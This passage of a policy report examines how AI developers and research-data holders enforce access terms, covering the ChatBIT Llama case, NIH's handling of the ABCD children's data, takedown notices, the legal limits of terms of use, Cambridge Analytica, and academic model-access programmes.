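Epoch gave two accounts of what its contract allowed it to tell contributors. Besiroglu wrote that the contract specifically prevented Epoch from revealing either who had paid for the work or that OpenAI had access to much of the data. Epoch wrote that the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both accounts could be true if Epoch was free to mention a company without naming it, which Besiroglu said it had done with some contributors. Either way, Epoch could have told contributors more than it did.

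Even the December announcement left out who owned the problems and who had the solutions. Epoch accepted that it had communicated badly, and Besiroglu wrote that it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they begin work, and to announce such arrangements publicly. These changes help contributors decide whether to take part, but they are less useful for checking whether a developer has kept to the agreed uses.

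### A military chatbot built on Llama

Meta's terms were much clearer about military use. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) revealed that institutions linked to China's army had adapted one of Meta's Llama models. Six researchers had described the result, ChatBIT, in a June 2024 paper. Two of their three institutions came under the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body. The researchers meant the tool to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions, according to The Japan Times (2024).

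Meta replied that using Llama for military purposes broke its terms. The Decoder noted in *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* that the company has limited control over how people use models it has released. The breach became known because the researchers published a paper about their work. A military laboratory that kept its work secret could have done the same thing without Meta or the press finding out.

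Accounts differ on which model the researchers used. The Japan Times names Llama 2 13B, while The Decoder calls it Llama-13B, which could mean the first LLaMA. If it was the first LLaMA, the researchers either had Meta's approval or were using a leaked copy, so vetting or containment would have failed as well as the limits on use. If it was Llama 2, Meta had made the model widely available and was relying on its licence alone to limit how people used it.

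It is also unclear whether the researchers knowingly broke the terms, though the answer made no practical difference to Meta. They were building a military tool, so they had good reason to check whether the licence banned military use, but neither Meta's reply nor the published reports show that they had read it.

### Children's brain data and a disguised purpose

Intent is much better documented in a case involving the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which has followed more than 11,000 American children with brain scans, tests and DNA samples. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, controls access to the data. McIntire (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* that a group of fringe researchers had used data from this study and an earlier one in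 Philadelphia to produce at least 16 papers claiming to find biological evidence for racial differences in intelligence. Mainstream geneticists have rejected the work as biased and unscientific.

Members of the group could not get the ABCD data themselves, because NIH accepts applications only from tenure-track professors or senior scientists whose institutions have authorised them. Bryan Pesta, then a professor of management at Cleveland State University, qualified. In April 2018 he applied for the Philadelphia data to study differences between the sexes. A month earlier, his collaborator John Fuerst had written to him that a focus on gender would be "a sneaky way" to get data for studying race. Another collaborator, Emil Kirkegaard, suggested that they "mask the nature of the study with usual medical terms". The emails came out in a lawsuit Pesta later brought against his university.

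Pesta denies misleading NIH, and his applications give him some support. The Sixth Circuit's appeals ruling in his lawsuit, *Bryan Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ* (2025), describes three of them. The first concerned sex differences, and the second concerned ancestry and mental health. The third mentioned intelligence and proposed separate analyses of white and African American participants. Pesta argued that this third application covered his work. NIH replied that it judged each project against its own application, and that a paper on intelligence did not fit the one on mental health.

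NIH also found that Pesta had uploaded some of the data to a server in the Netherlands without permission, to estimate the participants' appearance from their DNA. He called this an oversight. He had also failed to report a paper that appeared the day after he renewed an application, and he said he had read the rules as covering only papers already published. Any applicant can offer such explanations, and without the emails NIH would have found it much harder to tell a disguised purpose from research that had changed direction.

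#### How the group got a second dataset

NIH ordered Pesta to stop work on the Philadelphia data in September 2019. About a year later, while it was still investigating him, it approved his request for the ABCD data. It did not answer when the New York Times asked why it had approved the request. In 2021 it found that he had broken the agreement on the Philadelphia data and suspended his access to its repositories for three years. He had not yet published anything based on the ABCD data.

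The suspension came too late to contain the data. Pesta told university investigators that he had destroyed his copy, but he couldn't say for certain whether Fuerst had taken one from the computer in his home. Fuerst and others continued to publish, and a 2024 book of their papers mentioned the ABCD Study about 200 times. Some of his co-authors were also ineligible to use the data.

The ABCD Study's *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?* stresses that nobody released names, addresses or birthdays, and describes the episode as improper sharing and analysis. That is accurate, but it leaves out what upset the families. Several told McIntire they would never have taken part if they had known the data could be used to promote racial division. De-identification protects a child from exposure but doesn't prevent someone from using the child's data to disparage a whole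 group.

The ABCD Study's organisers had not told the families. The study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* says they feared causing distress and drawing more attention to the papers. It also says they learned about the papers from a researcher who had seen posts on social media.

NIH has since moved the data to a new platform with stricter access rules. Applicants must take training in responsible use and, according to McIntire, pass a knowledge test. The training should reduce accidental breaches, but it would have done little to deter people who had already discussed how to get round the rules. The platform also excludes anyone who has misused data before. That rule is better suited to deliberate misuse, but NIH approved Pesta's ABCD request before it had reached a finding against him, so the rule would have stopped him only if it also covered applicants under investigation.

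Checking applicants' credentials has a similar limit. British authorities had blocked Kirkegaard and his European colleagues from the country's genetic data because they were not genuine researchers. In the US, the group got past a similar check by finding a professor to apply. In 2024, according to a former NIH official and one of the ABCD Study's directors, a researcher in China obtained the same data by faking an affiliation with an American university.

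NIH discourages "stigmatizing research", a phrase that leaves a lot to reviewers' judgement. In early 2025 it removed skin colour, ancestry and ethnicity from the description of such research in its guidelines for one large genetic database. An applicant who wants to use that database to compare races may now have less reason to hide that purpose.

### How much misuse does NIH find?

NIH's records allow a rare comparison between deliberate misuse and other breaches. *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the US Congress's watchdog, GAO, lists 40 violations that NIH confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024.

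| Violation | Cases |
|---|---|
| No citation of the NIH database in a paper | 10 |
| Research outside the approved request | 7 |
| Security breach, such as a compromised server | 7 |
| Research outside the limits on secondary use, such as for-profit work | 3 |
| Access by unapproved people | 3 |
| Identifiers left in the data | 3 |
| Other | 7 |

GAO doesn't count a missing citation as a data management or security violation, which leaves 30 cases. In ten of these, recipients clearly failed to keep to the permitted uses. GAO notes that violations may be intentional or inadvertent but doesn't say how many were of each kind.

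McIntire found at least 63 incidents since 2007 in which NIH data went to the wrong people, served an unapproved purpose or became vulnerable to theft. NIH has approved more than 92,000 access requests in that time, so there is about one known incident for every 1,460 approvals. NIH probably hasn't found most breaches, so this low rate is weak evidence of compliance. It learns about violations from researchers' own reports, its reviews of their annual updates and final reports, and whistleblowers. It doesn't routinely audit whether researchers encrypt the data or restrict access to their servers. GAO recommended that NIH monitor compliance proactively, and NIH officials replied that comprehensive reviews would be difficult because of the amount of research involved.

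Those methods work best when researchers are honest. Researchers who make a mistake may report it, particularly as NIH often imposes no penalty on those who come forward and quickly fix the problem. Someone who has disguised a project from the start will write an equally misleading annual update, and is likely to be caught only if the results are published. Kirkegaard wrote that analyses the group never published would still be useful, because "they allow us to validate our beliefs privately".

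## What happens to people and institutions that break the terms?

Most people caught breaking a research-access agreement lose their access for a few months or have their files removed from a website. Lawsuits and fines are rare. The Cambridge Analytica affair led to by far the largest penalties, but nearly all the money came from Facebook, which had supplied the data, rather than from the people who misused it.

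The table lists the available sanctions, roughly from mildest to most severe, with one use of each.

| Sanction | Example | Did it stop the spread? | Did it punish the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | NIH warned a researcher who changed institutions and downloaded data without applying again | Yes, the researcher destroyed the copy | Barely |
| Account closure | OpenAI suspended Sora's early testers after some of them let the public in | Yes | Yes, along with testers who had done nothing wrong |
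| Takedown notice | Meta got GitHub to act against 403 repositories after the LLaMA leak | No, copies remained elsewhere | No |
| Institutional ban | UK Biobank banned four hospitals | No | Mostly colleagues of those responsible |
| Civil suit | Two Illinois residents sued Microsoft and Amazon over a face dataset | No | No, the companies won |
| Regulator's penalty | The US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion | No | The provider, not the recipient |
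| Prosecution | A British court fined the company behind Cambridge Analytica £15,000 | No | Slightly |

### Fourteen suspensions at NIH

NIH has published an unusually full record of how it treats people who break its rules. Its *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* counts 38 violations up to July 2018 among 42,292 approved requests for controlled genomic data, or about 0.09%. NIH's *Genomic Data Sharing* gives an earlier count of 27 among nearly 21,000 requests, so the next 21,000 or so approvals added only 11 known violations. Researchers may have become more careful, or NIH may have caught a smaller share of the breaches.

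NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes each of the 38 cases. About 20 began with a mistake by NIH or by the scientists who submitted the data. In one, a software bug recorded a rejection as an approval, and the applicant downloaded the data. Recipients were at fault in the other cases, about 18 in total, or one for every 2,350 approvals.

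The same correction probably applies to the 63 incidents that the New York Times reported in 2026. Adding these 38 cases to the 40 on GAO's later list, then leaving out five about publication dates and ten about missing citations, gives 63. If the newspaper counted this way, at least 19 of its incidents were errors by NIH or the data's submitters.

NIH suspended the recipient's access for a fixed period in 14 of the 18 cases. One suspension lasted a month, one lasted two months, six lasted three months and six lasted six months. NIH usually suspended access for three months if the research went outside the approved request, or six if it also broke the limits that the data's submitters had set.

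The length of a suspension had little to do with the risk to participants. A researcher who posted participants' details on a public database website lost access for three months. Three others lost it for six months because they published or presented results before an embargo ended, although NIH says such violations have no effect on the protection of participants. Embargoes give the scientists who collected the data time to publish first. NIH depends on those scientists to share their data, which may explain the longer suspensions.

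Reporting their own violations did not reduce researchers' penalties much either. One researcher told NIH about their own unapproved research and received the usual three-month penalty. Another reported an improper upload within 24 hours of learning about it, and NIH still imposed a six-month penalty, though this upload was more serious than most because three unapproved people had downloaded the data.

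NIH had more success than UK Biobank in getting users to confirm that they had destroyed data. Three of the datasets wrongly included people who had withdrawn or had not agreed to broad sharing. NIH asked everyone who had downloaded them to destroy their copies, and all 49 users of one dataset, all 64 of another and all five of the third confirmed that they had. UK Biobank is still waiting for about 700 institutions to confirm. NIH's users had done nothing wrong and could expect a corrected version, so they had good reason to cooperate. The summary doesn't explain how NIH checked that the copies were gone.

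#### A professor loses his job

NIH suspended Bryan Pesta for three years for misusing data on children in Philadelphia, six times as long as any suspension on the 2018 list. According to the Sixth Circuit's ruling, the provost of Cleveland State University called it the most serious sanction NIH had ever imposed on a lead researcher. The university's investigators found four kinds of research misconduct, including unauthorised use of the data, and in 2022 the provost decided to dismiss him despite his tenure. Pesta sued, arguing that the university had punished him for a controversial paper. The Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal in November 2025, and in 2026 he asked the US Supreme Court to take the case.

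Losing a tenured job is a far stronger deterrent than losing access to a database, but firing Pesta did not get the data back. NIH found that his collaborator John Fuerst appeared to have a copy and had refused to destroy it. The university could discipline Pesta but had little power over Fuerst, who declined to speak to its investigators.

Some specialists want harsher penalties. AMIA (2022), an American health informatics association, urged NIH to adopt a strong audit policy backed by civil and criminal penalties. The audits would probably matter more than the penalties. If NIH caught one breach in twenty, a six-month suspension would average only nine days per breach. Without routine audits, nobody knows the true detection rate.

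### Meta's takedown notices

A takedown notice works faster than a lawsuit because the website can remove the material without waiting for a court. On 20 March 2023, 17 days after the LLaMA torrent appeared, a contractor for Meta wrote to GitHub about llama-dl, a project that helped people download the model. According to GitHub's note on Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), GitHub applied the notice to the project and all its copies, 403 repositories in total, because Meta alleged that all or most of them infringed its rights to the same extent.

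This was a large removal for a single letter, but people could still get the weights from the torrents. The letter also included a request for GitHub to take action against the account holder. Removing the repositories made LLaMA a little harder to find, but didn't help identify or punish whoever had leaked it.

Anyone who loses files this way can send a counter-notice. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*, GitHub then restores the files within 10 to 14 days unless the complainant reports having gone to court. A counter-notice would have forced Meta either to let llama-dl return or to sue, which might have tested whether copyright covers model weights. Someone posted a draft counter-notice online, apparently written by a chatbot, arguing that LLaMA had no copyright because it was a product of mathematics and public data. The sender's name was still blank, so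 the draft is not evidence that anyone filed a counter-notice.

GitHub's guide to copyright takedowns warns that the procedure covers only copyrighted material, and that facts, including data, generally have no copyright. Users could challenge UK Biobank's notices to GitHub on these grounds, since a hospital diagnosis is a fact. Such notices probably work partly because few users want a legal dispute over files they should not have posted.

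People who modify a model can also receive legal letters. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a repost of a Reddit discussion, says that the Heretic Free Software Project removed all its altered versions of Llama after hearing from a firm that represented Meta. If this second-hand account is accurate, a letter was enough to make a public project comply, though the project could not recall copies that other people had already downloaded.

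Meta's reliance on copyright was awkward because the company trains models on other people's writing. It used copyright to protect its own model while arguing against the law for everyone else, according to a Business Insider article summarised in Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*.

### Why developers rarely sue

By December 2024, no AI developer had sued anyone for damages or an injunction for breaking its terms of use, according to Henderson and Lemley (2024) in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. The only penalties they knew of were some account suspensions. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think developers haven't sued because they might well lose.

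A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. A developer can sue an approved researcher who posts restricted weights online, if it can identify them, but it has no contract with a stranger who downloads those weights from a torrent.

Copyright normally fills this gap because it applies to everyone. A person who copies a novel without permission infringes the author's rights even if they have never dealt with the author. Open-source software licences rely on this. The law forbids copying the code without permission, and the licence gives permission only to people who follow its terms.

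#### Does anyone own the weights?

Henderson and Lemley argue that US copyright probably doesn't cover model weights. Copyright protects works by human authors, and although people select the training data and method, an automated process sets the billions of weights in a large model. The US Copyright Office compares someone who prompts an image generator to a client who gives instructions to an artist, and Henderson and Lemley think training a model is much the same. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

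One objection is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros in which companies distribute software, even though no person writes it directly. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates object code from a program that a person wrote, while weights have no human-written original.

A developer would have a weak case if it instead claimed that its weights are a compilation of the training data, because it rarely owns those data and collecting everything on the internet involves no creative selection. The claim would also help authors who are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain their books, since the developer would be making the same argument about its own model.

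Henderson and Lemley predict how judges would rule, and they describe the law as uncertain. Meta's contractor took the opposite view when it told GitHub, under penalty of perjury, that it represented the owner of an exclusive right.

#### When copyright law overrides a contract

Suing someone who did accept the terms can also fail, because federal copyright law overrides, or pre-empts, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and contract claims fall under state law. American courts disagree about when this rule blocks a contract claim.

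In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a ban on commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract binds only its parties, unlike a copyright, which binds everyone. Many courts follow that decision. But in 2022 an appeals court in New York ruled against Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius had accused Google of breaching its terms by copying the transcriptions. The court held that Genius was trying to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law, and Genius did not own the lyrics.

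Henderson and Lemley see distillation as almost the same situation. Developers generally say they don't own a model's answers, then forbid customers to train competing models on them. Of the terms they examine, Henderson and Lemley consider bans on competition the least likely to survive, since these also raise antitrust problems. Bans on harmful uses, such as impersonating a real person, have a better chance because they concern what someone does with the model rather than whether they copy it. Research-only terms fall in between. The Chicago court would probably enforce them, since *ProCD* was about a ban on commercial use, but the New York court might not.

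#### Trade secrets and hacking laws

Trade-secret law looks more promising for a model that a developer has shared with a few people under a duty of confidence. It can apply to an outsider who knowingly takes a stolen secret. But the protection ends once the secret becomes generally known, as LLaMA quickly did. The law also lets competitors work out a secret by studying a product. People who train their own model on another model's answers could claim to be doing that, although Henderson and Lemley think it is unclear whether such training counts.

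The main US hacking law treats unauthorized access differently from misuse of authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a computer system do not break this law merely by using the system for a forbidden purpose. An approved tester who ignores the rules is therefore probably not liable under it. The group that used Mythos Preview through a contractor's access might be, particularly if it used a key it had no right to.

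Developers also have a commercial reason to stay out of court. They train their models on material collected from millions of websites, often against those sites' terms. If a developer persuaded a judge to enforce its own terms strictly, it would strengthen the case of any website that wants to sue it for breaking that site's terms. Henderson and Lemley suggest this may be why Google had not taken legal action against companies that collect YouTube videos for training.

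### Are signed agreements stronger than website terms?

Henderson and Lemley write mainly about standard terms that millions of people accept with a click, or without reading anything. The best reply to their argument is that a negotiated research-access agreement is different. Judge William Alsup in California drew this distinction in one of the decisions they rely on most. In 2024, he threw out a claim by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that had collected public posts in breach of X's terms. He objected to X imposing its own version of copyright on hundreds of millions of users, and said he was not concerned with "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties".

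OpenAI's agreement for GPT-2 was much closer to that kind of contract. A university that had negotiated the terms, accepted unlimited liability and then leaked the model could hardly have argued that it never agreed to keep the model private. Its signed promise would also have supported a trade-secret claim. Henderson and Lemley accept that courts may enforce some terms against a user who actually entered into an agreement, especially where judges follow *ProCD*. The OPT-175B licence would have been a weaker basis for a claim because Meta did not negotiate it and it arguably allowed recipients to share the weights.

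A developer can bring a breach-of-contract claim against the university that signed the agreement, but not against anyone who later downloads the leaked file. To recover money from the university, the developer would have to show what it had lost. A company that gives a model away for research has no lost sales to claim, and OpenAI published GPT-2 itself a few months after giving researchers access. Suing a university over a free model would also discourage others from signing.

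Terms can influence people even when nobody threatens to sue. Henderson and Lemley cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to a contract even if the law wouldn't enforce it. Unfortunately, this restrains conscientious people most, since criminals have no reason to obey. For example, the licence for Meta's Llama 3.2 forbids users to get around its safety measures and makes no exception for researchers who test them in good faith, so a careful safety researcher may not run those tests.

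The published accounts of the LLaMA, Miqu, Sora and Mythos Preview breaches mention no lawsuit against the people responsible. Mistral only joked that whoever posted Miqu might give it credit. The closest recent court judgment was against Pesta, who had brought the case himself, and it concerned data rather than a model.

### Laws that reach people who never signed

Henderson and Lemley would prefer that legislatures ban harmful uses of AI directly rather than rely on developers' terms. A law applies to everyone, including people who obtain a leaked copy of a model. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that used altered open models to make fake intimate images of real people. The models' licences generally prohibited this, but none of the developers had sued.

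An Illinois law gives individuals similar power over their biometric data. It requires companies to get people's consent before collecting measurements of their faces, and lets them claim $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. In 2019, IBM gave researchers a dataset called Diversity in Faces, which contained about a million photographs from the website Flickr and measurements of the faces in them. Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, two Illinois residents whose photographs were in the dataset, sued several companies that had obtained it, including Microsoft and Amazon.

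The plaintiffs did not have to show that anybody had broken IBM's terms, because the Illinois law gave them rights of their own. In October 2022, however, a federal judge in Seattle ruled for Microsoft and Amazon because the companies' relevant conduct had not taken place mainly in Illinois. A state law can cover people who never signed a contract, but it may not apply to conduct outside the state, and datasets rarely stay within one state.

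### Cambridge Analytica: who paid?

In 2014, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, launched a personality quiz on Facebook that around 270,000 people installed. Facebook let apps collect information about users' friends at the time, so Kogan obtained data on up to 87 million people. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook said he had presented the app as academic research and had broken its rules by sharing the data. Kogan replied that the app's terms had openly allowed him to sell the data.

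Facebook learned about the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015. It removed the app, told those involved to delete the data, and accepted their written confirmation that they had, much as UK Biobank does when a project ends. In March 2018, newspapers reported that copies still existed.

| Who paid | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | £500,000 | Penalty from the UK's data protection regulator, 2018 |
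| Facebook | $5 billion | Penalty from the US Federal Trade Commission, 2019 |
| Facebook | $100 million | Settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, 2019 |
| Meta, as Facebook's owner is now called | $725 million | Settlement with US users, agreed in 2022 |
| SCL Elections, the company behind Cambridge Analytica | £15,000 | Criminal fine in the UK, 2019 |

Facebook's $5 billion penalty covered more than this breach. The Federal Trade Commission accused the company of misleading users about their privacy more generally, in violation of an order it had accepted in 2012. SCL Elections received its criminal fine for ignoring the British regulator's order to give an American professor the data it held about him, not for breaking Facebook's terms. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, settled with the Commission, which required them to delete the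 data but did not fine them. Cambridge Analytica had closed in 2018.

Regulators pursued Facebook because it had legal duties to its users and, unlike an insolvent consultancy, could afford to pay. Penalties this large give a data holder good reason to check what recipients do. They also give it a reason to avoid the risk of being fined for a recipient's actions by no longer sharing data with researchers at all.

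## Do academic access programmes deliver what they promise?

Academic access programmes mostly give researchers a small, temporary allowance of free use of the same models that paying customers use. OpenAI and Anthropic describe these allowances fairly clearly but publish little about how many researchers use them. Researchers have also asked to know how developers trained a model, to keep working on one version of it, and to test its safeguards without losing their accounts, but the programmes rarely provide any of this.

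### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

People who study the safety and social effects of AI can apply to OpenAI's Researcher Access Program for up to $1,000 of API credits. The credits work with any publicly available OpenAI model and expire after 12 months. OpenAI reviews applications every three months. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, successful applicants then wait four to six weeks for their credits, so somebody who applies just after one review could wait four months or longer. Researchers cannot extend the credits or take them to a new university, though they can apply again.

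How much testing $1,000 pays for depends on the research. Suppose a short answer costs ten cents and a long task that the model carries out by itself costs five dollars. The grant would then pay for 10,000 short answers or 200 long tasks. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* attempts, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a success rate near 50%, that is about one percentage point for the short answers and seven for the long tasks. A researcher who divided the 200 long tasks equally between two models could not reliably tell them apart unless their scores differed by about 14 points.

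OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* welcomes research papers about the company's API, but its contracts with safety evaluators require them to get approval before publishing anything. OpenAI has also invited safety researchers to test unreleased models. The *Early Access Terms* (2024) allowed them to use the models only for safety research and let OpenAI interrupt or cancel the service.

A much larger programme, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, is for scientists who use AI in their own work. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported its launch on 29 July. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, OpenAI promised free access for 100,000 researchers through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer at selected institutions. Each successful applicant could invite four collaborators. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol Pro,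 one of the company's strongest at the time.

Under the terms in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, which took effect on 23 November 2026, a successful new applicant gets three seats on ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan, for up to 12 months. This reduces a full team from five people to three, although collaborators may now come from other institutions. Researchers with earlier awards keep their original terms. The change could help OpenAI reach more teams, because at launch each collaborator counted towards the total of 100,000. On that basis, the programme has room for about 20,000 full teams of five or 33,000 of three.

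Anthropic makes a similar distinction between studying AI and using it. Its External Researcher Access Program gives API credits for safety research. The chemist Lavinda (2026) reports in *After the Award* that Anthropic has also announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for verified scientific research groups.

| Programme | Main purpose | What recipients get | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Studying AI's safety and social effects | Up to $1,000 of API credits | 12 months |
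| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Scientific research | Three Plus seats | Up to 12 months |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | AI safety research | API credits | Not stated |
| Claude Team plan for scientists | Scientific research | Free or discounted seats | 365 days |

None of these is a trusted-access programme like Project Glasswing.

### From an award to permission to use it

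Researchers who win an award may still need their university's permission to use it, because universities have their own rules about software, data and student participation. Lavinda calls this the "authorization gap" and looked for it in the published terms of academic programmes.

Lavinda screened 15 access routes on 19 September 2026 and kept ten. The five excluded were three whose deadlines had passed and two general cloud-credit schemes that didn't explicitly mention AI. Six of the ten came from AI developers, three from universities or a consortium, and one from a US public agency. Two separate AI-assisted passes then coded each programme's public terms against a fixed list of questions.

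| Finding | Programmes out of ten |
|---|---|
| Stated at least one eligibility rule | 9 |
| Gave no duration | 6 |
| Reported no measure of use or outcome | 7 |
| Did not say who was responsible for how people used the access | 5 or 7, depending on the pass |
| Did not clearly let recipients start work without further action by their institution | 8 or 9, depending on the pass |

Across all ten programmes, each pass found only three hidden requirements that depended on an applicant's university, though Lavinda had expected many. The terms were much clearer about who could apply than about what happened after an award.

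The last row of the table is the weakest evidence, although it sounds the most serious. The two passes agreed on only five of the ten programmes, and chance alone would have produced about three agreements. The row also combines definite obstacles with possible and unclear ones. Only one pass found a definite obstacle, and only in Anthropic's plan for scientists. The two passes could also have made the same mistakes, since AI did much of the reading in both. The finding on duration is firmer because it concerns a plain fact and the passes agreed completely. One of those six gaps has since closed, as OpenAI now gives a duration for its academic seats.

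The missing measures of use matter most for judging providers. OpenAI reported at launch that about 1.3 million people a week used ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, but that figure covers ChatGPT users in general and doesn't show what recipients of free seats did with them. Lavinda suggests that programmes report how many awards researchers use, how long they take to start, and whether they still use the model after, say, 90 days.

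#### One request, 18 days

Lavinda also followed one award, a 25-seat workspace for a scientific team, through an unnamed US university. Lavinda was both the lead researcher and the workspace's administrator. The university's policy was that staff should contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda asked for permission to let supervised students use the workspace with public or unrestricted research data, and the system automatically issued a ticket. After 18 days nobody had approved the request, refused it or asked for more information, and the university still hadn't replied when Lavinda published the study.

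Eighteen days is not long for a university to review new software. Lavinda supplied the starting date, chose the case and took part in it, so the trace shows that an award can stall this way but not how often it happens. The university caused the delay. The provider had supplied the seats and could have counted them as delivered while the students were still waiting for permission to use them.

A delay in getting the university's permission affects researchers more under some terms than others. OpenAI's academic seats run from the day the company sets up the account, so a researcher who gets permission first can use the full period. But its API credits expire a year after OpenAI grants them, even if the university has not yet agreed. OpenAI also lets some universities manage the academic seats themselves, which should help where the IT department is willing to take part.

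### Can researchers keep their access?

A year is enough for many experiments but too short to follow a series of models as developers update them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in 12 African projects between 2022 and 2025. None of the access programmes they used offered long-term access that renewed automatically. Each award covered one project or a fixed amount of credit, after which researchers had to apply again.

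Some teams had to combine several awards. IrokoBench, which tests language models in 17 African languages, relied on short-term support from five sources, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle. AfroBench, which covers 64 languages, used credits from Google and OpenAI and has a smaller version meant to be affordable for others to run. None of the projects documented pre-release access to models, so their findings on proprietary models came too late to influence the developers' release decisions.

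Adan and colleagues argue that relying on a provider for credits limits researchers' independence, because those who need more credits have a reason to avoid upsetting the provider. That incentive exists, but in none of the 12 case histories did a provider withdraw access over a critical finding. In one project, the team tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic using free credits from OpenAI, which also employed several of the co-authors. Adan and colleagues don't report that OpenAI's involvement influenced the results.

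The study rated two projects as highly independent. The Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI paid for computing with a foundation grant, and a group of South African universities used its own computers and cloud services it paid for. Neither is a good example of how to study a company's private system, because both teams mainly trained or adapted their own models. The rating criteria also favoured them, because Adan and colleagues treated grant money as under the researchers' control but company credits as only partly so, although grants run out too. They acknowledge that their definitions account for part of the link between independence and control of resources.

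Adan and colleagues also looked at three joint tests by government AI safety institutes, and their findings suggest that money is only part of the problem. In the July 2025 test, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore's institute ran them. Kenya had no documented role in running models in any of the tests, and neither did Canada, a much richer country. Either country may have preferred this arrangement, but a partner that never runs the models may be unable to repeat a test later or check a surprising result.

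The study's account of programme terms contains at least one error. It lists the duration of OpenAI's researcher grants as undisclosed, but OpenAI's programme page gives it as 12 months. This error doesn't affect the main point about renewal, which OpenAI's terms confirm.

### What people who study models asked for

Researchers had explained their needs well before the current programmes began. Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers and analysed 66 safety papers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). Seven interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said access often determined which projects they could pursue. One described settling for other projects to avoid access limits.

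The papers show which kinds of research an API could support at the time. Only six of the 66 relied on an API alone, and five of those tested how models behaved. None of the 19 papers on making models follow people's intentions relied on an API alone, and neither did any of the 25 on how models work internally. Those researchers used models built by their own organisation or models whose weights anyone could download. The sample leans towards industry because Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five AI organisations and added papers that cited those. University researchers wrote only 18 of the 66, and 10 of those 18 used openly available models.

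Lack of information about a model can also undermine research that its API supports. One author tried to explain a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it with human feedback. After publication, the author learned from several credible sources that this assumption was wrong, so the explanation no longer applied.

Bucknall and Trager recommended a special research API with five main features:

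- information about a model's size, training data and later training
- the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, and control over how it chooses among them
- stable versions that remain available after newer models appear
- the ability to train a model further
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

They also recognised why developers might refuse. Disclosing even a model's size could encourage competitors to build one as large, and detailed access could spread dangerous capabilities. They suggested giving the most sensitive access only to trusted researchers, possibly under confidentiality agreements. This access would help researchers understand a model, but confidentiality agreements could prevent them from publishing their evidence.

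The problem of changing versions is easier to solve, and some developers had made progress by 2024. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) found that Google offered fixed versions of its Gemini models and announced when it would withdraw them. OpenAI offered a technical workaround. But a fixed model isn't enough if the developer changes the filters around it. OpenAI's and Google's image generators, for example, had added hidden text to users' requests to make the people in the pictures more diverse. A researcher who repeated a test after such a change could mistake a new filter for a change in the model.

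OpenAI's current academic programmes offer many more seats but do little about these older requests. They provide credits or seats for OpenAI's ordinary products, and their terms don't promise training details, continued access to old versions or a view of a model's internal workings. Researchers can see less than before in one respect, because Anthropic's defences against distillation also hide the full text of its models' reasoning.

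### Bans and safe harbours

Researchers who test a model's safeguards often have to ask it for things its developer forbids, such as help building a weapon. Harrington and Vermeulen noted in 2024 that such a researcher looks the same to the developer as someone with bad intentions. They cited earlier research showing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Such cases seemed fairly rare, but researchers who tested whether Midjourney's image generator copied protected works lost several paid accounts without a refund.

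Of the six developers in the Mozilla report, only OpenAI had a process for appealing against a suspension. Harrington and Vermeulen wanted every developer to have one, with a faster route for researchers. OpenAI still directs suspended researchers to an appeal form in its help centre, and its researcher programme doesn't exempt participants from the ordinary usage rules. A research grant may therefore pay for safety tests that put the recipient's account at risk of suspension.

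It can also be hard to tell from the rules whether a study is allowed. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five developers' terms as of November 2025. OpenAI prohibited national security uses without its approval, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct way to request it. Anthropic restricted systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical and safety purposes. This restriction could affect ordinary research on loneliness or political attitudes. Bans on passing off a chatbot as a person could also rule out common psychology experiments.

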